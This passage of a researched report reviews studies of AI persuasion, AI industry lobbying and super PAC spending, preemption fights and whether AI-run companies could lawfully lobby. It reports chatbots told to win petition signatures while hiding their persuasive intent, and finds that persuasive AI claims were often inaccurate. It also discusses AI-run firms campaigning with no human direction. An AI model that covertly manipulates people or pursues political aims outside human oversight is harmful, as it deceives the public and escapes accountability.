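The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

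The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants largely failed to notice which claims were false. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a similar problem in earlier work, where AI's most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

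This is uncomfortably similar to Wagner's account of companies burying agencies in technical material, since much of the effect in both cases comes from quantity. But an agency has weeks to check a claim, and the company's opponents have every reason to point out its mistakes. Hackenburg's participants had neither that much time nor an opponent to correct the AI. In a half-hour meeting, nobody could get through as much material as the unrestricted AI delivered. If speech slowed the AI down as the researchers' restriction did, we might expect it to persuade about as well as a champion debater. That would still be valuable to a company, because it can run many copies.

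An older test was less favourable to AI. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), had 5,267 people either talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or join a placebo group. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. They found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the video. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and compared them with people typing, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the models improved or a short video is more persuasive than a skilled person typing.

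Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this by telling some participants that a policy message came from an "expert AI model" and others that it came from a human policy expert. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports that the messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, and that the labels did not change this effect even though most participants believed them.

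Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after talking to them for about six minutes. That was roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The researchers found larger effects in Canada and Poland.

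### Raising money and getting signatures

A company that wants public support usually needs people to do something, such as write to a legislator. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

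The donations were real, so participants couldn't just say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But giving away part of a pound that somebody has just handed you is much easier than writing a cheque to a political campaign.

Getting people to take political action is closer to the work of a lobbying campaign than changing their opinions is. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues told chatbots to get people to sign real petitions without revealing the intent to persuade. The chatbots succeeded. Conversations packed with information, which work best for changing people's opinions, were less effective at getting them to act. A company might therefore need different scripts for making a rule unpopular and for getting people to complain about it.

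### From an opinion to a policy

Most of the change in opinion doesn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation.

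It is also hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, an article on the work by Chen and colleagues, describes this difficulty as a substantial limit on what the chatbots can do in the real world. A US congressional district had around 650,000 residents in 2008. Suppose a company persuaded 2% of them, or 13,000 people, to have a conversation like those in the experiments. If each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion in the district would move by about a quarter of a point. Ten months later the difference would be 0.04 points. Recruiting people would be less of an obstacle if they already talked to the company's software every day for other reasons, as they might in a production web.

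Officials are a far smaller audience than voters. In Southern California, two board members could have reversed the vote on gas appliances. A company that could move officials by even a few points might gain more than one that talked to 13,000 voters. But the evidence is very thin, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested AI persuasion on officials, legislative staff or policy experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) included an experiment on officials, but it tested whether a prompt about the long-term effects of AI changed what they thought of the technology.

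Officials could be harder to persuade than the public, since they hear from advocates constantly and know more about their subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was a little smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, but having read about an issue like the minimum wage is very different from having the expertise of a committee's chief economist.

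Information can sometimes change legislators' votes. ModernAction mentions a Yale field experiment in which legislators who saw real polling from their districts voted in line with it, while the votes of those who didn't see it were unrelated to local opinion. The poll results were useful because they were true and the legislators didn't already have them. A company could commission honest polls and send only the favourable ones, but if it used AI to invent public support, somebody might check.

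Officials also consult chatbots on their own initiative. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. The share who said AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%. That could include anything from checking a date to forming an opinion. If officials often use AI to form opinions, the firms that build the models could gain a lot of influence. That influence would come from deciding which positions their models will argue for, which Hackenburg and colleagues point out firms can do even if everyone has equal access to the models.

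### Trust, access and the work behind a meeting

Many people who know Congress would object that none of these experiments resembles lobbying. A lobbyist deals with the same offices for years and depends on their trust. Donors may get meetings that letter writers don't. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* concludes that building relationships influences lawmakers more than sending them identical emails. Nay thinks campaign donations are arguably more influential than any writing task he gave the model.

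The objection is strong against the idea that good text alone could win. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI's lead may not hold over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

Much of a lobbyist's work happens before the meeting, and AI can do a lot of it. BriefGlance's *The New Corporate Lobby* (2026) reports that 91% of congressional staff say it would help to know how a policy would affect their own district, but only 9% often receive this information. The underlying survey needs a closer look before anyone relies on the exact numbers, but the gap is plausible. Software can easily repeat an analysis of a bill's effects for each of the 435 districts, which would be tedious for people.

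Language models are becoming competent at tasks related to lobbying. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites work by Loffredo and Yun, who showed that AI agents can do labour-intensive legislative research. It also cites Kreutner and colleagues, whose model scored 0.79 at predicting votes in the European Parliament, where 1 would be perfect. But it warns that the results of such simulations can change with the wording of the prompt. A majority of US political consultants surveyed by their trade association reported using AI every day for work (AAPC, 2026).

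If trust and analysis are both necessary, cheaper analysis most helps those who are already trusted. A company with one well-connected lobbyist could give her the equivalent of a hundred researchers, while a company with no connections would produce the same briefings but struggle to get anyone to read them. On this view, AI would mainly strengthen established lobbies. A small charity that has good relationships with a few legislators but can't afford researchers would also gain.

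### Campaigns that no person directs

None of these studies tested an AI system that chose its own political goal and campaigned for it, and no other published experiment on lobbying seems to have done so. Weiss picked the website and wrote the program that filed the comments. Kreps and Kriner chose the issues, the side each letter took and the recipients. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI its position and strategy, and paid people to listen to it. Nay's model came closest because it decided which bills were relevant, but Nay had to tell it what the company wanted from those bills.

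An AI-run company would have to do several things that these researchers did themselves: decide which rule was worth fighting, find the officials who could change it, choose between a quiet briefing and a public campaign, and notice when the plan was failing. Good writing doesn't guarantee any of this, as the Alkermes letter showed. But today's models are far better at long tasks than the one Nay used.

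Researchers could test parts of AI lobbying fairly safely. They could give an AI system a fictional company and a budget, let it plan a campaign, and have former legislative staff judge it against one by professional lobbyists without knowing which was which. They could also send honest, openly labelled AI briefings to a random half of a legislature and compare the votes, much as the Yale researchers did with polls. Letting the system pursue its own aims with real legislators would be harder to justify, because a successful experiment might change the law.

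## What has the AI industry's money bought in US politics?

No experiment has tested whether AI can win a policy fight, but companies that sell AI have fought several since 2023, and federal disclosures record much of what they spent. People run these companies and choose their political aims, so their record doesn't show how well AI would lobby, but it gives some idea of what a company can achieve by spending money to influence AI policy. By early December 2026, President Trump had issued an order that many in the industry welcomed, and one state had weakened its AI law after an AI company sued. The industry had not obtained a federal law overriding state AI rules, the main aim of its richest political network.

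### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total is probably too high, because a US lobbying report gives one sum for all the issues it covers. If a company lobbies on AI, taxes and copyright, outsiders can't tell how much it spent on AI.

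In the first quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) cites this count from Issue One, which campaigns for political reform. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of the 307.

Specialist AI companies spend much less than the older technology companies, but their spending has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million in the third quarter of 2026, both records. Adding the first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp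 Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Meta spent more in the first six months of the year than the two companies together spent in nine.

Infobae reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, a figure from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the other two, but it doesn't explain the extra $1.7 million, so the lower figure is safer to use.

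Companies spend some of this money for reasons other than preventing regulation. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on military procurement during a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while it tried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Record lobbying didn't prevent this, and some of the spending was probably a response to it, so heavy spending may reflect trouble with the government rather than influence over it.

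The companies also lobby against each other. In Illinois, Munis reports, OpenAI supported a bill to shield developers of the most advanced AI from liability for certain disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic supported another bill, which would make developers publish safety plans and would set up a system for reporting dangerous incidents. A figure for "AI industry lobbying" combines both companies' lobbying, just as Brulle's total for climate lobbying included both supporters and opponents of a climate law.

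### How the super PAC networks work

The larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules on AI. Its main super PAC collects the money and passes much of it to two others, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The money is presumably split this way partly because Democratic voters might distrust a leaflet from a group that also helps Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that a related nonprofit, Build American AI, can advertise on issues without naming its donors.

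Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has one arm for each party. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Scripps News reports that its main fund-raising body had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta has created two super PACs of its own, one focused on state elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to candidates who favour AI.

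Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Such a group raises a very large fund, backs friendly candidates in both parties, and spends heavily against one or two opponents to warn everyone else. Leading the Future still held $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even that money may have had some effect, because the warning can work before the group spends anything.

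The advertisements don't need to mention AI. One of the first supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned investment in American technology, but not AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Voters would have learned nothing from it about the policy its sponsors cared about. That makes sense if the aim is to elect a grateful legislator rather than to change opinions of AI. It also means that research on how well AI changes opinions tells us little about this kind of spending.

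### The 2026 elections

The two networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished a close second.

The side that spent less won the primary, but it is hard to know what it gained. The governor had already signed the RAISE Act, and Bores's defeat didn't repeal it. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) adds that the spending turned the primary into national news and raised Bores's profile.

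According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the election cycle, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported were elected to Congress in November, with two races still uncalled when the report was published. Many of the 48 were in safe seats, and many had little record on AI. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state laws on AI.

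Leading the Future's allies had their most expensive defeat in South Carolina, where they supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats won nearly everywhere that night. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe national conditions that strongly disfavored Republicans, so Graham could have lost whoever paid for her advertisements. Her opponents' claim that voters were rejecting AI is therefore no better supported than the claim that super PAC money wins elections.

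News outlets have published very different figures for the same spending. KERA News (2026) gives $43.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, for example, and Stan gives $79 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* puts the support for Graham at over $2 million, less than half of Stan's figure. Most of these differences come from what each outlet counted:

| Subject | Figures | Likely reason for the difference |
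|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's funds | $125 million (Scripps News); $140 million (NDTV Profit) | The larger figure is what donors had committed, and Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million |
| Support for Bores | $15 million (NDTV Profit); nearly $19 million (Arizona Capitol Times) | The first is Public First alone, the second covers three AI-focused groups |
| Support for Graham | Over $2 million (Daily Caller News Foundation); over $4.1 million (NDTV Profit); $4.8 million (Stan) | The lowest is American Mission alone, and the highest adds a linked group, Building the Future. The middle figure may be an earlier count |
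| All AI super PACs | $43.3 million (KERA News); $79 million (Stan) | The first covers congressional races up to the summer, the second covers House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |

The two networks' own totals add up to about $117 million, well above $79 million. Some of the difference is spending on other offices, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First's self-reported figure may also include costs that an outside count of candidate spending leaves out.

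### Why a high win rate proves little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, or 89% if we leave out the two uncalled ones. We can't tell from these rates how many would have won without the group's support. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 of the 48 to win (38 plus 4) even if its money doesn't change any votes. These odds are made up, but they are roughly what we would expect for a group that mostly picks safe seats.

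For the same reason, Public First's 59% win rate doesn't show that its money was less effective. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Its record looked excellent in July, when every candidate it had supported except Bores had won a primary, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Leading the Future's candidates had by then won 25 primaries and lost one.

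White's *Election results* examines 88 seats where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money on the primaries. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent went to the winning side, because some of the contests they lost were very expensive.

Some of the money spent on safe seats may still have mattered, though. In a district where one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas, including Gober, for whom it paid nearly half of all the advertising (Texas Tribune, 2026). A candidate like that may owe a super PAC a great deal even if he never faces a close election in November. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries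 at $27.38 million. The group believed money was more effective in primaries, both in making candidates known and in shaping their approach to AI policy.

A candidate who wins with a group's help may not support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the group's position, though he may have held that view regardless of its support.

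The money's most important effect may be to discourage legislators from writing bills, which is hard to measure because nobody can count bills that were never written. A legislator in another state might have seen $8 million spent against Bores and decided not to write one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that this kind of intimidation was the purpose. There are signs that it didn't work very well. Wiener and Rutinel won after writing the same kind of law that had made Bores a target, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the super PACs.

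Leading the Future also finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent. HR NEWS, citing an analysis The Intercept published days before the vote, reports that only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had the money to spend more on close races, but with so many voters suspicious of AI, it apparently saw few where more spending was likely to help. A rich AI-run company could face the same problem, and a larger fund wouldn't solve it.

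Close observers disagree about whether the money worked. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter rules on political spending, told Scripps News before the election that it was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ghosh's claim can't be tested until that Congress has voted. Even then, researchers would need to compare members a network supported with similar members it ignored, and account for networks choosing people who already seem to agree with them.

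### The attempt to override state AI laws

The industry's achievements are easier to judge by following one policy that much of it wanted, federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Technology companies argue that they can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

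The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, placed in a large budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national law, but Congress didn't pass one.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. None of this is a statute,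 and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the suspension. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to publishing information about risks, outside audits and reporting incidents.

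On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan announced that she would change this part of the bill to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A company that wanted one set of rules would gain little from a floor, since any state could still require more.

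The industry and its allies did better in some states than in Congress:

- In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version drops many important requirements for safety and testing.
- In Utah, the White House wrote to a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.
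- In Connecticut, the CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway.

Colorado comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Policy there moved in the direction an AI company wanted, and the company openly pushed for it. But the company used a lawsuit, which doesn't need a large political fund, and it had the federal government on its side. People also disagree about whether the old law was in the public interest. In Utah the pressure came from a White House that already favoured preemption, so it is hard to say what any company's money added. As in the net neutrality case, the industry did best with officials who agreed with it.

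Stricter rules can also benefit companies, as *Law Proofing the Future* warns, so a company that funds campaigns for regulation deserves the same scrutiny as one that funds campaigns against it. Anthropic might gain if its rivals found new safety rules harder to meet than it did. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold exempts small developers, so the bill doesn't look like the barriers to newcomers that Stigler described. Its effect on competition between the largest companies is harder to predict.

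### Money, votes and meetings

Older research on money in politics makes these results less surprising. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there is so little money in US politics. If donations reliably bought policy, companies with billions of dollars at stake should give far more than they do. They reviewed earlier studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress, and found that only about one in four supported the idea that contributions buy votes. In their own analysis, contributions had little relationship with legislators' votes once the researchers accounted for differences between legislators and between their constituents.

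The same puzzle applies to AI. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion when it spent $2.15 million on lobbying in one quarter. If a few million dollars reliably bought results, we would expect the company to spend more. However, the 2003 study predates super PACs and examined recorded votes, which come at the end of the process. Donors may have more influence over which bills reach a vote or what a committee quietly removes from them.

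*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, is the study Brulle cites of 98 policy issues in which lobbying money had little consistent effect. They don't conclude that wealth is unimportant, because existing policy already reflects the past victories of the powerful. A group that wants to keep that policy therefore starts with an advantage that doesn't appear in any comparison of budgets.

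This helps to explain the fight over preemption. States could already regulate AI, so companies that wanted preemption had to get a law passed, whereas opponents of the 2009 climate bill only had to stop one. The preference for leaving things alone therefore worked against industry this time. It will work in industry's favor if the new Congress tries to pass strict federal rules. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, and Democrats hold 56 seats. The industry may be able to block strict rules even though it couldn't get preemption passed, and in the production web stories the companies mostly need to block laws.

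Donations seem to help people get meetings. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

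The researchers chose at random which offices learned about the donations, so the difference can't be due to donors being better informed or having more interesting requests. But the experiment measured only who attended the meetings, not what anyone did afterwards. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, a meeting is useful because it lets the lobbyist offer that help. An AI-run company could buy this kind of access if the law allows it to donate, though somebody would still have to attend the meeting.

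The most valuable decision an AI-related company has recently obtained seems to have depended on access to the president. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI, to approved customers in China. Lau, Frame and colleagues write that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. Nvidia also increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, but a larger budget can't create that kind of relationship.

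The decision may not last. None of the approved chips had reached China by May 2026, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments. By November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Opponents can reverse a favour from one official more easily than a law, and Huang's closeness to Trump had become a reason for Democrats to investigate the company.

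### Looking for capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned the industry's influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

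These interviews took place before the super PACs existed, so they are now mostly useful as history. They suggest where to look, since people close to policymaking can notice things that never appear in a disclosure form. But although 15 of the 17 experts thought of agenda-setting, that count doesn't measure how often companies succeed at it, and experts who know each other may repeat the same stories.

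*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways that companies can capture policy into 27 mechanisms in five categories. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common mechanisms was "narrative capture", in which companies try to change how officials think about regulation, often by arguing that it stifles innovation. The paper concludes that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

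The study is a useful catalogue of what companies try, including methods that cost little and don't appear in spending reports. It can't establish how common these methods are in general, because journalists choose what to report and large public events attract many speeches about innovation. It also can't show that a method worked, since a minister who hears that regulation stifles innovation may already think so or may ignore the claim.

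Counting an argument as capture is also difficult because, by Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture has to move policy away from the public interest. Someone who says that a rule would stifle innovation may be protecting profits and may also be right. To judge whether the argument counts as capture, a researcher needs an independent assessment of the rule's benefits and drawbacks. Researchers could also search the same articles for attempts by campaigners and charities to influence officials. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the companies behaved differently from others who wanted something from the negotiations.

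A stronger study would follow one piece of legal text over time. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would suit this, since its wording, its authors and the dates of its changes are public. Researchers could compare the versions with what each company asked for, and interview the staff who wrote them. The clause's largest change so far came two weeks after an election and moved it away from what the CCIA and Leading the Future wanted.

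## Could a company run by AI lawfully lobby, donate and speak?

People run the companies that paid for the lobbying and super PACs of 2026. AI systems run a few tiny businesses, but people still make many of the important decisions in them.

One of the best documented AI-run businesses is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and board games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders of the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run the shop. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and schedules the staff. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

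Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says the company's AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). This is an exaggeration. The founders signed the lease, and Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the shop's workers. When Luna, the AI manager, cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of the policy it had written.

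The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's September account of a shop with no customers. A business like this has no money to spend on lobbying. But the founders opened it to find out what AI managers get wrong, so its losses are weak evidence of how a better-funded company with newer models would do.

### A company with no human members

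US law treats a company as a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. An AI system that directs a company can use these powers without having any rights of its own. The easiest arrangement is for human owners to let software make the decisions and never overrule it. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but those directors can approve whatever the software recommends.

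Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that a company could have no people in charge even on paper. He uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US business whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
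3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software doesn't have to be intelligent, but Bayern notes that it would probably need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

The legal dispute is about whether an LLC can continue to exist without members. In a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019), Bayern explains that more than twenty states base their LLC laws on the same model act. Under the act's default rule, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can replace this rule and let the company continue indefinitely.

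Matt Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, thinks courts would not allow it. By Bayern's account, Scherer argues partly that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the statute allows an LLC to survive for a time without members.

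Bayern is probably right that a definition can't settle the matter. But New York's exception is mainly meant to let somebody replace the last member, for example after a death, so it is weak evidence that a company can operate without members forever. No court appears to have decided the question.

Bayern also describes alternatives that don't need a memberless company. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or an LLC could have 1,000 members who barely know each other and an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. Twenty of them could then accept a small payment to always vote no. Only one state would have to permit such an arrangement, because states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is registered. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders might never find out about the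 arrangement.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, considers all this dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) uses that term for legal entities with no human controllers. He expects them to be most successful at crime, since nobody can imprison software, and doubts that any one government could regulate them. US states compete to register companies, so an entity can avoid one state's rules by moving to another, as the companies in Grey and Segerie's version of the production web threaten to do.

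LoPucki adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with a law that made many companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

His warning depends on whether software can earn its own money. He cites a view, common at the time, that programs as sophisticated as those that had beaten the best chess and Go players could run profitable businesses. Andon Market's losses eight years later suggest that this view was too optimistic, though the technology is improving quickly.

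A memberless LLC would add little to a company's power to lobby. Its founder would have to give up the company and its profits, and would risk a court dissolving it. An owner who keeps the company and follows the software's advice can lobby for the same rules without either drawback.

### What companies may spend on elections

LoPucki lists spending money on political campaigns among the rights of an algorithmic entity, citing *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Bayern claims only that software could use a company's basic powers, such as owning property, and treats constitutional rights as a separate question.

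In *Citizens United*, a nonprofit challenged rules that restricted its film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the government can't ban companies from spending their own money on political speech, provided they don't coordinate it with a candidate. Companies may buy advertisements for or against candidates, and since an appeals court decision later that year, they have also been able to fund super PACs.

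These rights would probably cover a company with human shareholders, even if software wrote all its advertisements. They are less certain for a company with no people in it. The Court's majority defended the speech of "associations of citizens", a phrase that poorly describes an LLC without members. But the majority also reasoned that speech can inform the public whoever the speaker is, and that reasoning would also cover an advertisement from an AI-run company.

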